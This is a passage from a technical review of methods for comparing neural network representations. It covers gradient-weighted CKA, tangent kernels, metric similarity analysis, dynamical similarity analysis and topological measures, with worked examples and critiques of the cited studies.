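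In recordings from the visual cortex of 31 mice, differences in noise between animals were about as large as differences in average responses, and the two were only weakly correlated. The differences in noise were the larger of the two when the mice saw six striped patterns, but the smaller when they saw 119 natural scenes. Duong and colleagues found a similar reversal between untrained and trained variational autoencoders, networks that encode each image as a Gaussian distribution. They suggest that the ratio between the differences in noise and in average responses might indicate how complex a representation is, but they leave the idea for later work, and so far it is based on a resemblance between two quite different kinds of data.

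Duong and colleagues' largest experiment covered 1,800 trained autoencoders, with six training objectives, six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds. They predicted each network's properties from those of its nearest neighbours. This worked for most properties, including the training objective and even the random seed. Since the seed can be predicted this way, the features that one of these networks learns may reflect its starting weights as much as the images. The researchers therefore warn against interpreting the features too readily.

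Without the Gaussian assumption, the number of samples needed to estimate the Wasserstein distance grows very quickly with the number of neurons. The energy distance needs fewer samples and no Gaussian assumption. It satisfies the triangle inequality in theory, but estimation errors can cause small violations, which Duong and colleagues correct in a final step.

### What the axioms leave open

The metric axioms exclude inconsistent distances, but they don't guarantee that a distance is useful. For example, setting the distance to 0 between equivalent layers and 1 between all others gives a metric, but it would be useless for clustering.

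More realistic metrics can also rank the same representations differently. For example, X = [2u, v] has the same patterns as [u, 2v] but with their strengths exchanged, and it shares only its strong pattern with [2u, w]. The arccosine of CKA puts X 62 degrees from [u, 2v] and 20 degrees from [2u, w], while angular Procrustes distance is 37 degrees for both. With full whitening, the angles are 0 and 60 degrees, reversing CKA's order. All three are metrics, so the choice between them has to depend on which differences matter for the question at hand.

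A guarantee about clustering has the same limitation. It can ensure that networks in one cluster are close under the chosen distance, but if that distance mostly reflects architecture, the clusters will too. The guarantee also covers only the chosen probe inputs, and no axiom rules out a poor choice, such as the cat and the truck alone. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the geometry of a representation may be only loosely connected to the algorithm the network carries out. Their metrics also don't directly capture topological features, such as whether the representations of the inputs form a ring.

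To show that a distance tracks something of interest, we have to test it against facts that weren't used to compute it, such as a brain region's place in the hierarchy, a network's accuracy or its behaviour. Ding and colleagues used behaviour to test Procrustes distance alongside CKA. In the autoencoder experiment, many of Duong and colleagues' predictions improved when they included the noise as well as the average responses. The distances with and without noise were both metrics, so the improvement came from the extra information rather than from satisfying the metric axioms.

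## What changes when gradients are compared as well as activations?

CKA and the shape metrics compare activations but not how the rest of the network uses them. Two networks can arrange the probe inputs identically at one layer and use that arrangement for different tasks. Tang, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients*, tried to capture this difference by comparing gradients as well. They label the paper a work in progress.

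### A gradient for every input

A layer's activations for an input, which Tang and colleagues call features, give the input's location in activation space. The feature gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to those activations. The loss is the quantity that training lowers, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to a label. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so moving the features the opposite way lowers it. Computing feature gradients takes only one forward and one backward pass per input. Gradients with respect to the weights have one entry per weight, and collecting them separately for every input is much more computationally demanding.

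Tang and colleagues average the gradient over all possible labels instead of using the true label, and they derive the weight for each label from the network's own prediction. The weights can't be the predicted probabilities themselves, because the average would then always be zero. Suppose a classifier uses softmax to turn its final scores into probabilities, and gives class k the probability p. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score for class k is p − 1 if k is the label and p if it isn't. Weighting these two values by p and 1 − p gives an average of p(p − 1) + (1 − p)p = 0. By the chain rule, the average gradient is then zero at every earlier layer as well.

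To avoid this, Tang and colleagues flatten the prediction by taking the square root of each probability (a power of β = 0.5) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A prediction of (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.75, 0.25). The average gradient at the final scores is the original prediction minus the flattened one, or (0.15, −0.15).

Tang and colleagues describe the gradient as the direction and intensity with which an input should move to lower the loss. But the labels come from a flattened copy of the network's prediction, so lowering this loss makes the network less confident, whether or not it was right. For a two-class prediction, the gradient is zero when the classes are evenly split and close to zero when the prediction is nearly certain. It peaks at 0.15 when one class gets about 90% and falls to 0.01 at 99.99%, so moderately confident predictions tend to count the most.

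### Multiplying the two tables

The method computes one Gram matrix from the features and another from the gradients, then multiplies them entry by entry. For inputs i and j, with features f and gradients g, the result is

k(i, j) = ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩ × ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩

This is again a Gram matrix, so it can go straight into CKA or NBS. Its entry k(i, j) is the inner product of the tables gfᵀ for inputs i and j, where each table contains every product of one gradient entry and one activation.

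Two inputs can have similar features but opposite gradients. Suppose their features are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and the network's final scores depend steeply on the second neuron and not at all on the first. The network may then be 90% sure that one input is a cat and 90% sure that the other is a dog. The cosine similarity of the two inputs is 0.98 on features and −1 on gradients, so the product is −0.98. Under Tang and colleagues' definition, inputs to the same network can't have identical features and opposite gradients, because identical features lead to identical predictions and therefore to identical gradients. They could if the gradients came from the true labels.

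Suppose two networks, A and B, have the same features for the cat, dog, car and truck photographs, X = [2u, v] from the earlier examples. A uses its first neuron to separate animals from vehicles, while B uses its second neuron to separate the smaller member of each pair from the larger. Each network's gradients lie along the neuron it uses and have the same length for all four photographs.

| Tables compared | Cosine without centring | Cosine with centring |
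|---|---|---|
| Features | 1 | 1 |
| Gradients | 0 | 0 |
| Product | 0.47 | 1 |

The last row shows how much centring matters here. Let J be the table with 1 in every cell, and let W be the table with 1 where the two photographs are the same or are paired as cat–truck or dog–car, and −1 elsewhere. The product table is J + W/4 for network A and J/4 + W for network B. Centring removes J and leaves each network with a multiple of W, so the difference between the tasks disappears.

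Tang and colleagues call their measure centred kernel alignment, but their printed formula has no centring step. In this example the uncentred formula works better, because centring would remove the part that comes from the average of gfᵀ over the inputs, which reflects which activations the loss depends on. Applying standard CKA to the product table therefore gives a different measure from theirs.

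### Which changes leave the product unchanged?

Suppose we replace the features f with Af, where A is an invertible matrix, and let the next layer undo the change so that the network's outputs stay the same. By the chain rule, the gradient g becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀg. The new kernel is

(fᵢᵀ AᵀA fⱼ) × (gᵢᵀ (AᵀA)⁻¹ gⱼ)

If A is a rotation or reflection, AᵀA is the identity matrix and neither factor changes. If A multiplies every activation by c, the first factor is multiplied by c² and the second is divided by c², so the product is the same even before CKA normalises it. If A stretches some directions more than others, the two changes generally don't cancel. The measure therefore has the middle level of invariance, along with CKA and Procrustes distance.

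Suppose we stretch network A by halving its first neuron's activations, doubling its second's, and adjusting the next layer to compensate. The stretched copy computes the same function as A, but its product table is a multiple of J/4 + W. Without centring, this table scores 0.47 against A's and 1 against B's, although B performs a different task. The copy and B score only 0.47 on features and 0 on gradients, so multiplying the tables makes the two networks look more alike than either table does alone. In both, the task depends on the weaker of the two activation patterns, but we can't tell from the product table which pattern that is.

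Tang and colleagues also tried other combinations. Adding the two tables makes the result depend on the scale of the activations, because doubling the activations multiplies the feature table by four and divides the gradient table by four. Multiplying features by gradients neuron by neuron before computing a single Gram matrix loses the invariance to rotation. They also tried a combination from optimal transport, and report that the product of the two tables gave the pattern they wanted.

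### Comparing networks on different datasets

CKA needs two tables of the same size whose rows refer to the same inputs. Tang and colleagues also wanted to compare networks trained on different datasets, each on its own data. They used sketching, a form of random compression, to reduce every dataset to the same number of rows:

1. Assign each input at random to one of M buckets, and give it a random sign, +1 or −1.
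2. In each bucket, add up the signed feature vectors, and separately add up the signed gradient vectors.
3. Compute the M-by-M Gram matrices of these sums and multiply them entry by entry.

The experiments used 512 buckets, and the results did not differ significantly with 128. With 10,000 images and 512 buckets, each bucket holds about 20 images, and computing the score from the compressed tables is roughly 7,000 times faster if the time grows with the cube of the table's size.

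If two networks receive the same images in the same buckets, sketching approximately preserves the relations between their neurons. For this case, Tang and colleagues give a bound on how far the sketched CKA can be from the full one. However, the published proof replaces one norm in the error term with a smaller one, so the stated error is smaller than the earlier steps justify, especially for dissimilar networks. The bound also assumes a sketch of the combined table gfᵀ, whereas the printed algorithm adds up features and gradients separately, so if images of a cat and a truck share a bucket, the algorithm's product includes terms that pair the cat's features with the truck's gradient.

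When the two networks use different datasets, their rows don't correspond. Bucket 1 might contain twenty random animals and vehicles for one network and twenty random house numbers for the other. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a theoretical guarantee is difficult in this case. The random signs make the off-diagonal entries of a feature table average to zero, so two unrelated feature tables agree systematically only on their diagonals, where every entry is a squared length. How much the diagonal stands out depends mainly on how many directions the activations spread over. Without matching images, the score therefore compares a summary of each layer.

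The product tables also tend to have positive off-diagonal entries. An input's random sign enters both the feature sum and the gradient sum, so it cancels when the input's own features are multiplied by its own gradient. The average size of the off-diagonal entries therefore depends on the average of gfᵀ over the dataset. Suppose two 512-by-512 tables have 1s on the diagonal and entries of size 0.1 everywhere else. The uncentred score is about 0.16 if those entries have random signs, but 1 if they are all positive, even though the tables have no image in common. A high score across datasets may thus mean that two networks have similar averages, even if they don't arrange any inputs in the same way.

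One check would be to split a dataset in half, sketch the halves separately and compare a network with itself. Tang and colleagues don't report such a control.

### The test on 33 networks

Tang and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks and one ResNet-50 on each of three datasets, making 33 networks in all. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers with ten classes of digit. For the main test they compared ResNet-18 networks at the output of each residual block. They decided in advance that a good measure should produce three orderings:

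1. Two networks trained on the same dataset should be more similar than two trained on different datasets.
2. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks should be more similar to each other than either is to SVHN networks, because both CIFAR datasets contain natural images.
3. CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks should be more similar than CIFAR-100 and SVHN networks, because CIFAR-10 and SVHN both have ten classes.

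Features alone gave high scores within a dataset and low scores across datasets, which satisfied the first ordering, but Tang and colleagues could not interpret the differences among the low scores. They plotted the scores for gradients alone but did not discuss them. The product of features and gradients satisfied all three orderings with both CKA and NBS.

The first ordering is an easy test because networks trained on the same dataset also share their probe inputs, while networks trained on different datasets share none. Almost any measure should therefore score same-dataset pairs higher. The number of classes affects the gradients directly, so it could help produce the third ordering even if the networks' hidden layers did not contribute. For example, if a network gives its top class 90% and divides the rest evenly among the other classes, flattening lowers that 90% to 50% with ten classes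 but to 23% with a hundred.

The third ordering is also debatable, since recognising digits has little in common with recognising animals and vehicles besides the number of classes. All three orderings are the researchers' expectations, and they didn't test whether the scores predict an independent outcome, such as how well a network adapts to a new dataset.

Tang and colleagues inferred that what a network learns on a harder task transfers better to easier ones. When they compared every block with every other, all the blocks of the CIFAR-100 networks were highly similar to the earlier blocks of the CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks. The last two blocks of the SVHN networks were unlike those of the CIFAR networks, which they attributed to very different decision boundaries. Both explanations are possible, but the comparison crosses datasets, so the scores have the problem of unrelated buckets, and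 Tang and colleagues warn against interpreting them further.

### Task2Vec and the Fisher–Rao distance

Tang and colleagues ran the same test on two earlier methods that use gradients. *Task2Vec* (Achille, Maji and colleagues, 2019) compares tasks using one fixed network trained on ImageNet, called the probe network, and retrains only its last layer for each task. It then uses the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix to estimate how much the network's predictions would change if each weight changed slightly. These estimates are averaged within each filter, and the distance between two tasks is the cosine distance between their normalised lists of averages. On tasks that involved telling species apart, these distances correlated well with the species' taxonomy.

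Task2Vec failed when Tang and colleagues tested it on separately trained networks instead of a single probe network, giving pairs of SVHN networks lower similarity scores than pairs of one SVHN and one CIFAR network. This is expected because filters, like other hidden neurons, are numbered arbitrarily. Achille and colleagues had already pointed out that Fisher matrices from different networks aren't directly comparable, which is why they fixed the probe network. The failure shows that Task2Vec is unsuitable for comparing separately trained networks, but it isn't evidence against the method's original use.

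The second method uses the Fisher–Rao norm, a measure of a network's complexity. To compute it, one takes the inner product of the network's output and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, finds the root mean square of this product over the inputs, and multiplies the result by the number of layers plus one. Tang and colleagues defined the distance between two networks as the difference between their norms divided by the square root of the norms' product. This distance separated the CIFAR-10 networks from the others but could not distinguish CIFAR-100 networks from SVHN networks. Because the method reduces each network to a single number, very different networks can have a distance of zero.

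### Why Tang and colleagues preferred CKA to NBS

Both CKA and NBS satisfied the three orderings, so Tang and colleagues based their preference for CKA on a separate analysis. They took networks trained on one dataset, ran other datasets through them, and measured the size of the average of gfᵀ. They divided this size by each score's normalisation factor. With CKA's factor, the ratio was higher for the training dataset. With NBS's factor, SVHN had the highest ratio whatever the training data. They concluded that CKA was the better index, at least in their experiments.

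The two ratios aren't comparable as printed. Doubling every gradient doubles the average of gfᵀ, but it multiplies CKA's factor by four and NBS's by two, so the CKA ratio halves while the NBS ratio stays the same. Gradients are likely to be smaller on data that a network has learned to classify confidently, which by itself would raise the CKA ratio for the training dataset. This leaves little reason to prefer either score for this purpose.

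### Gradients with respect to the weights

The neural tangent kernel is a better-known gradient table. For each pair of inputs, it contains the inner product of the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to all its weights, which indicates how much a small training step on one input would change the output for the other. Tang and colleagues' kernel has a similar structure. If we insert a linear layer that initially passes the features on unchanged, the derivative of the loss with respect to that layer's weights is gfᵀ.

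In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) compared networks by kernel distance, which is one minus the cosine between their tangent kernels, also without centring. They trained a ResNet20, copied it at different points in training, and then trained each pair of copies further on differently ordered data. Pairs that separated later ended with a smaller kernel distance, disagreed on fewer test images, and differed less in which ReLU neurons were active. Because the copies shared their starting weights and early training, this link between kernel distance and behaviour may not extend to networks trained from different seeds.

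The stage of training at which the kernel is computed also matters. In theory, the tangent kernel of a very wide network barely changes during training with small steps, but in Fort and colleagues' networks it changed rapidly at first. When they fixed the kernel after three or four passes through the data and continued training with it, the error was less than a third of that obtained with the initial kernel. Comparing initial kernels, as *Spectral Analysis of Hard-Constraint PINNs* (2025) does with CKA over 1,000 random seeds, therefore can't show what networks have learned.

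Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, question the theory more broadly. They found that when they added a layer to a network and made the corresponding change to its tangent kernel, the two prediction errors did not change in matching ways. This makes it risky to treat the kernel as a full account of a trained network. Researchers can still compare the kernels of two trained networks, since that requires only the networks' current derivatives.

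A more recent use is in distillation, where a student network learns from a teacher's outputs. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares teachers and students on CIFAR-10 by applying CKA both to their tangent kernels and to the Gram matrices of their last hidden layers. The two scores followed similar trends, but the activations were generally more alike than the tangent kernels. The scores are not independent, because the last hidden layer's Gram matrix is one of the terms summed to form the tangent kernel. As *GradPCA* (2025) explains, "NTK alignment" refers to the alignment between a network's own kernel and the function it is learning, so a paper on the subject may not compare two networks.

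Other work uses weight gradients to compare two inputs within one network. Rácz and Daróczy (2021), in *Gradient representations in ReLU networks as similarity functions*, measured how much more similar inputs with the same label are, on average, than inputs with different labels. In a five-layer network on CIFAR-10, they could widen this gap by dropping less important weights from the comparison, though they say they need more experiments to understand why. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2019) also compares inputs by the inner product of their gradients, and one of its NeurIPS reviewers worried that such a statistic might be very unstable during training. One could compute a table of similarities between inputs for each of two networks and compare the tables with CKA, but neither paper does so.

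### How researchers use gradients to compare models

Klabunde and colleagues list three measures under the heading of gradients and adversarial examples, not including Tang and colleagues' kernel. The most direct takes the derivative of each output with respect to every pixel and computes the cosine similarity between two networks' results, ignoring signs. The networks don't need to be aligned, because the pixels are the same for both. The other two measures use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, with the help of gradients, to push a network towards a wrong answer. One measures how often examples built for one network also fool the other, and the other compares how strongly the same altered inputs change each network's predictions. Klabunde and colleagues class all three as functional measures because they concern outputs rather than hidden layers.

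Gradients are also used to trace where a language model came from. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) presents TensorGuard, which randomly perturbs a model's inputs, summarises the resulting gradients in each layer as a fingerprint, and groups models into families by the distances between fingerprints. TensorGuard requires access to the model's weights, but ZeroPrint, the method in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), works without them because it estimates gradients from the model's responses to queries. Both methods aim to detect copying, so a good fingerprint should distinguish two independently trained models even if they have learned the same thing, whereas a measure of representational similarity should score them as alike.

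Tang and colleagues' method seems to have had little uptake. Tang's released code cites the paper only as a preprint, and the measures in the ReSi benchmark all use only activations. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) tests new measures on that benchmark against 24 baselines.

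## How can curved or topological structure be compared?

A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up but may be curved overall, like the surface of a ball. Researchers who compare networks use the word in two ways. In the first, each point on the manifold is a whole representation, and shape metrics, for example, measure the distance between two such points. In the second, the manifold is the curve or surface that a single layer's activations trace out as an input changes smoothly, and the aim is to compare the manifolds of two networks. Most of this section concerns the second use.

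The Riemannian distance belongs to the first. It is the length of the shortest path between two matrices through the curved space of positive definite matrices, which have only positive eigenvalues. For Gram matrices K and L, it equals the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of the eigenvalues of L⁻¹K. For X = [2u, v] and Y = [u, 2v], the strengths along u and v have ratios of 4 and ¼, so within that plane the distance is √(1.39² + 1.39²), or 1.96. Between X and [2u, w] it is infinite, because the second layer has no strength along v. *Using distance on the Riemannian manifold to compare representations* (Shahbazi, Shirali and colleagues, 2020) applied the distance to brains and models and found it less susceptible to sampling bias than the alternatives tested. The rsatoolbox documentation page *Riemannian Distances* describes a version that mixes in a noise matrix and is slower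 to compute because it has to optimise the mixture.

### Measuring length along a curve

Suppose the probe inputs are photographs of a ball at different positions t, from left to right. Layer A encodes the position as (t, 0), which gives a straight line. Layer B encodes it as (cos t, sin t), which bends the line around a circle of radius 1. The derivative of the activations with respect to t is (1, 0) for A and (−sin t, cos t) for B. Both derivatives have length 1, so moving the ball by 0.01 moves the activations 0.01 along the curve in either layer. Adding up these small steps gives the same length along the curve in A and B, however far the line bends.

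Straight-line distances do change. The table compares A and B over many evenly spaced positions, for three ranges of t.

| Shape of layer B | Length along the curve, both layers | End-to-end distance in A | End-to-end distance in B | Linear CKA | Angular Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half circle | 3.14 | 3.14 | 2 | 0.97 | 24° |
| Full circle | 6.28 | 6.28 | 0 | 0.43 | 57° |
| Two turns | 12.57 | 12.57 | 0 | 0.11 | 74° |

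Geometers call lengths along the curve intrinsic and straight-line distances extrinsic. An intrinsic comparison shows no difference in any of the three rows, while CKA and Procrustes distance show a large one in the last two. The intrinsic answer isn't obviously better. On the full circle, layer B gives the same activations to a ball at the far left and a ball at the far right. The usual argument for ignoring a change is that the next layer can compensate for it, but no later layer can tell these two positions apart.

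With more than one input coordinate, the derivatives form a table called the Jacobian, J, with one row per neuron and one column per coordinate. It describes how the activations respond to the input, whereas the feature gradient describes how the loss responds to the activations. For any small input step δ, the matrix G = JᵀJ gives the squared length of the resulting step in activation space, δᵀGδ. Mathematicians call G the pullback metric because it carries lengths in activation space back to the inputs. "Metric" here doesn't mean a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so "pullback matrix" is clearer.

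### Metric similarity analysis

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, compare networks through these matrices. Their method, metric similarity analysis (MSA), has four steps:

1. At one input, compute the pullback matrices G₁ and G₂ of the two networks.
2. For every direction in which the input could change, divide the squared length of a small step in network 1 by its squared length in network 2. Let λ_max and λ_min be the largest and smallest ratios, which are the extreme solutions of G₁v = λG₂v.
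3. Compute the distance at this input, 1 − √(λ_min/λ_max), which Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino call the spectral ratio.
4. Average this distance over the input manifold, in proportion to how densely the data cover each part of it.

Suppose the cat, dog, car and truck are the corners of a continuous range of images, with one coordinate running from vehicle to animal and the other from large to small. The centred layer stretches the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 1, so G₁ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The stretched layer does the reverse, so G₂ has 1 and 4. The ratios of G₁'s diagonal entries to G₂'s are 4 and ¼, and the distance is 1 − √(1/16) = 0.75. This corresponds to a similarity of 0.25, compared with 0.47 for linear CKA and 1 for CCA.

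Rotating a layer's activations leaves G unchanged, and so does bending the surface without stretching it. Changing the coordinates that describe the inputs alters both pullback matrices but not the ratios between them. Multiplying G₁ by a constant multiplies every ratio by the same amount, which cancels in step 3. The constant can differ from input to input, so magnification that is equal in all directions does not affect MSA. A one-dimensional manifold has only one direction, so the MSA distance is always zero, and the ball example needs lengths along the curve instead. MSA also cannot detect the difference when one network magnifies the region around a class boundary equally in every direction and another leaves it alone.

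MSA is a pseudodistance because different geometries can have distance zero, but it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Let a be the similarity between the first and second networks at some input, and b the similarity between the second and third. The disproportion in stretching between the first and third can't exceed the product of the other two disproportions, so their similarity is at least ab and their distance at most 1 − ab. Since (1 − a)(1 − b) can't be negative, 1 − ab is at most (1 − a) + (1 − b), the sum of the other two distances. Averaging over inputs preserves the inequality. Replacing the spectral ratio with the Riemannian distance between G₁ and G₂ would restore sensitivity to scale but remove the upper limit of 1.

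Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prove that MSA and Procrustes distance can disagree as much as possible. Rolling a flat sheet k times around a cylinder leaves the MSA distance at 0. The Procrustes distance, adjusted for overall size, is √(1 − 4/(k²π² + 1)), or 0.79 for one turn and 0.99 for five. This cylinder passes through itself, as the circle did, but they point out that a tightly wound spiral, or Swiss roll, would not.

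Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino also construct the opposite case by adding fine ripples within a flat sheet. As the ripples become smaller and more frequent, every activation approaches its original value and the Procrustes distance falls to 0, while the MSA distance rises to 1. They present this as a difference that extrinsic measures fail to detect. It could equally count against MSA, because a later layer that responds smoothly to its input would produce almost the same output with or without the ripples.

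With a narrow bandwidth, CKA with an RBF kernel depends on small distances. With dense sampling and a bandwidth close to zero, it too becomes a function of the pullback matrices. But Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino show that it depends only on the determinant of their average, which loses information about direction. Doubling lengths along one coordinate and halving them along the other lowers this CKA to 0.8, and so does doubling them along both. The MSA distances for these two cases are 0.75 and 0. These CKA scores assume the same fixed bandwidth for both networks. Setting the bandwidth relative to the median distance, as Kornblith and colleagues did, would bring the score for uniform doubling back to 1.

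### Rich and lazy networks

The main experiment compares two ways a network can learn the same task. In the rich regime, the hidden layer learns features suited to the task. In the lazy regime, the hidden layer stays close to its random starting state, and the output layer relies on the features already there. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino produced the two regimes by changing the spread of the starting weights, from a standard deviation of 0.1 for rich networks to 10 for lazy ones. The inputs were points on a disc placed in a 100-dimensional space, and the classes were equal slices of the disc. The networks had one hidden layer of 500 neurons with a tanh nonlinearity, which flattens at −1 and 1.

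Procrustes analysis scored the rich and lazy networks as almost perfectly similar, whereas MSA scored them as much less similar than networks from the same regime with different seeds. When the researchers varied the regime, the number of classes (two or five) and the seed, MSA similarity fell steadily as networks shared fewer of these settings. The other methods, including CKA and CCA, gave only slightly lower scores to rich–lazy pairs. The intrinsic differences were concentrated near the class boundaries.

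Procrustes, representational similarity analysis and CKA with a nonlinear kernel nevertheless ranked these comparisons in the same order as MSA, with a rank correlation of 1. For CCA, the correlation was 0.74. The extrinsic measures therefore did detect the difference between regimes, but their scores fell in a narrow range near the top of the scale. A researcher who reads a score of 0.98 as "the same representation" would be misled, but comparing it with the scores of other pairs might prevent this mistake.

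Some of the difference exists before training. The rich networks started with small weights, so tanh was nearly linear and the hidden layer barely distorted the disc. The lazy networks started with large weights, which put most neurons' outputs near −1 or 1 and made the geometry irregular and dependent on the seed. Training then reshaped the rich networks and left the lazy ones mostly unchanged. A low MSA score between the regimes therefore reflects both what the rich networks learned and how the lazy ones started.

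Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino also applied MSA to two larger models. In ResNet18, they used a two-dimensional range of images interpolated between three photographs, and found that the geometry changed gradually from layer to layer. For Stable Diffusion XL, which generates images from text, they interpolated between four text prompts. Each point stands for a probability distribution over images, so they replaced G with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly that distribution changes with the prompt. The geometry changed systematically as they increased guidance, a setting that makes images follow the prompt more closely but also makes them less varied. Both results show that the calculation is feasible at this scale, but each covers only a small part of the possible inputs.

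### Networks that change over time

A recurrent network's activations also change from one moment to the next, and two such networks can follow the same rule of change while arranging their states differently. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) in 2023 to compare the rules. They record activations over time, combine several successive moments into one longer vector, and fit a matrix that predicts the next vector from the current one. This gives a matrix A for one network and B for the other. The distance is

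min ‖A − CBC⁻¹‖

over all rotations and reflections C.

For example, suppose A multiplies the first coordinate by 0.9 and the second by 0.5 at each step. If B does the same with the coordinates exchanged, a reflection aligns the two matrices and the distance is 0. If B instead uses the same multipliers as A but also adds 0.4 times the second coordinate to the first, no rotation or reflection removes the difference, and the distance is 0.31. Another version of DSA compares only the eigenvalues of the two matrices, which are 0.9 and 0.5 in every case, so it gives a distance of 0 for both comparisons.

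DSA and similar methods start from the idea that two systems are equivalent if a continuous, reversible map carries every trajectory of one onto a trajectory of the other. Such a map may stretch distances, so equivalent systems can still differ under MSA. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino illustrate this by moving an oscillator from a flat plane onto a curved bowl, where it goes through the same cycle but the lengths along the surface are different. Later, *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) presented a quicker method, and *Beyond DSA* (2026) presented another comparison based on equivalent trajectories.

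To compare MSA with DSA, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino trained recurrent networks and state-space models on a memory task. Both kinds of model update an internal state over time, but a state-space model's updates are linear within each block. Each model received two angles in turn and had to reproduce them after a variable delay. The possible pairs of angles form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding time as a third coordinate gives 3-by-3 pullback matrices, which describe both the geometry of the torus and how it changes over time.

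They then compared the trained recurrent network with the other models. Under representational similarity analysis, it was as similar to an untrained state-space model as to a trained one. DSA separated the architectures better, but under it untrained recurrent networks were most similar to trained state-space models. Only the MSA scores reflected both architecture and training. MSA had a rank correlation of 0.8 with each of the other two methods, which had a correlation of only 0.4 with each other. These correlations are based on few comparisons.

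It's less clear that DSA was wrong. Only the recurrent network kept a similar geometry throughout the delay, and Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino suggest that the two architectures may store the angles by different mechanisms. If so, training wouldn't necessarily make their dynamics more alike.

### Comparing clusters and loops

Topology disregards lengths and describes only the properties of a shape that survive continuous stretching and bending, such as how many separate pieces it has and whether it contains a loop. A finite set of activations is a collection of separate points, so topological methods first need a rule for which points are close enough to join.

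Representation topology divergence (RTD), which Barannikov and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares how inputs are connected across all distance thresholds. As Klabunde and colleagues describe it, the method divides each network's Euclidean distances by their 90th percentile, joins inputs that lie closer than a threshold, and follows the connected pieces as the threshold rises. In the centred layer, the cat is 2 from the dog and the car is 2 from the truck, while the next smallest distances are 4, so the animals and vehicles form two separate pieces at any threshold between 2 and 4. In the stretched layer, the cat is 2 from the car and the dog is 2 from the truck. If we join inputs that are close in either layer, all four photographs therefore form one piece. This disagreement lasts from 2 to 4, a length of about 0.45 after dividing by the 90th percentile. RTD adds up the lengths of such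 intervals, so it's zero for equivalent representations and grows as they differ.

Barannikov and colleagues trained VGG-11 and ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and used RTD to compare the activations during training with those of the finished network. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), a survey, reports that RTD fell as training went on. Most reasonable measures of dissimilarity would also fall as a network approaches its final state, so this result is more a basic check of RTD than evidence for using topology. The survey also reports that RTD between trained models correlated well with how often their predictions disagreed, but that this relationship needs more experiments.

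*The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2023) describes a topological version of representational similarity analysis that keeps some information about distance. It sets every distance below a threshold l to 0 and every distance above a second threshold u to 1, with a linear transition in between. Lin and Kriegeskorte reason that differences among very small distances are mostly noise, and that once a network can easily tell two inputs apart, moving them further apart makes little difference to what it can compute. If l and u are close together, the resulting table of distances shows little more than which inputs are neighbours. If l is 0 and u is the largest distance, it is the ordinary distance table.

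They also define a table of path lengths between inputs, where each step along a path must be shorter than u. To test what path lengths add, they placed 40 points along a figure 8 that crosses itself in the middle, and along a second figure 8 whose strands pass close together without touching. They then bent a copy of each. The ordinary distance tables mainly separated the flat shapes from the bent ones. The path lengths were much more sensitive to the crossing, because it provides a shortcut between many pairs of points.

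Tests on real networks gave less reason to prefer topology. Lin and Kriegeskorte trained ten nine-layer convolutional networks from different seeds on CIFAR-10 and showed each one 62 images of objects. They then tried to identify each layer of one network from the average tables of the other nine. Tables that emphasised topology did about as well as tables that emphasised geometry when the distances had little noise, but worse at noise levels of 0.2 or more. This may be because a sharp threshold can turn a small error into a change from neighbour to non-neighbour, even though the method is meant to suppress noise.

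A test on brain scans of 24 people, covering eight visual regions, gave a similar result. The best thresholds lay at 40% and 65% of the ranked distances, but the topological and geometric tables did not differ significantly (p = 0.434). One can therefore discard much of the detail among the smallest and largest distances and still identify a region, but doing so has no practical advantage over using the full table.

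### Sampling, derivatives and scale

Methods based on thresholds need enough probe inputs to trace the surface. With five evenly spaced points on the half circle, the path from neighbour to neighbour has a length of 3.06, close to the true 3.14. With three points it is 2.83. A threshold smaller than the gaps between points breaks the curve into pieces, while one larger than the gap between two turns of a roll joins inputs that are far apart along the surface. With sparse data, there may be no threshold that avoids both errors. RTD avoids choosing a single threshold, but *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026) points out that RTD's values have no upper limit and depend on the number of inputs, and proposes a normalised score instead. Because of this dependence, RTD scores from different subset sizes aren't directly comparable. Klabunde and colleagues give the default as an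 average over ten subsets of 500 inputs each.

MSA doesn't need a threshold, but it does need derivatives. Software can compute these exactly for an artificial network, but for brain recordings, researchers must first fit a smooth model to the activity, which typically takes dense sampling. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino acknowledge that CKA and representational similarity analysis work better with sparse data. Their bound on the estimation error depends on how accurately the fitted model reproduces the derivatives, and the ripple example shows why accurate activations aren't enough. The bound also gets worse when a layer almost flattens some direction of the input. If one network flattens a direction completely and the other doesn't, the distance at that input is 1, and if both flatten the same direction, the ratio is undefined. This could cause problems for classifiers, which often learn to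 ignore differences within a class.

MSA also requires a known range of inputs described by a few coordinates, such as two angles or the proportions in a blend of three photographs. Natural images don't come with such coordinates, so researchers have to choose a slice of them to examine, and two networks that warp one slice in the same way may warp another quite differently.

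## Why do the measures disagree about the same pair of networks?

Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity between the middle layers of networks trained from different seeds. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to match the layers of such networks and were correct 99% of the time. The two studies used different networks, but the measures can give equally conflicting results for a single pair of layers.

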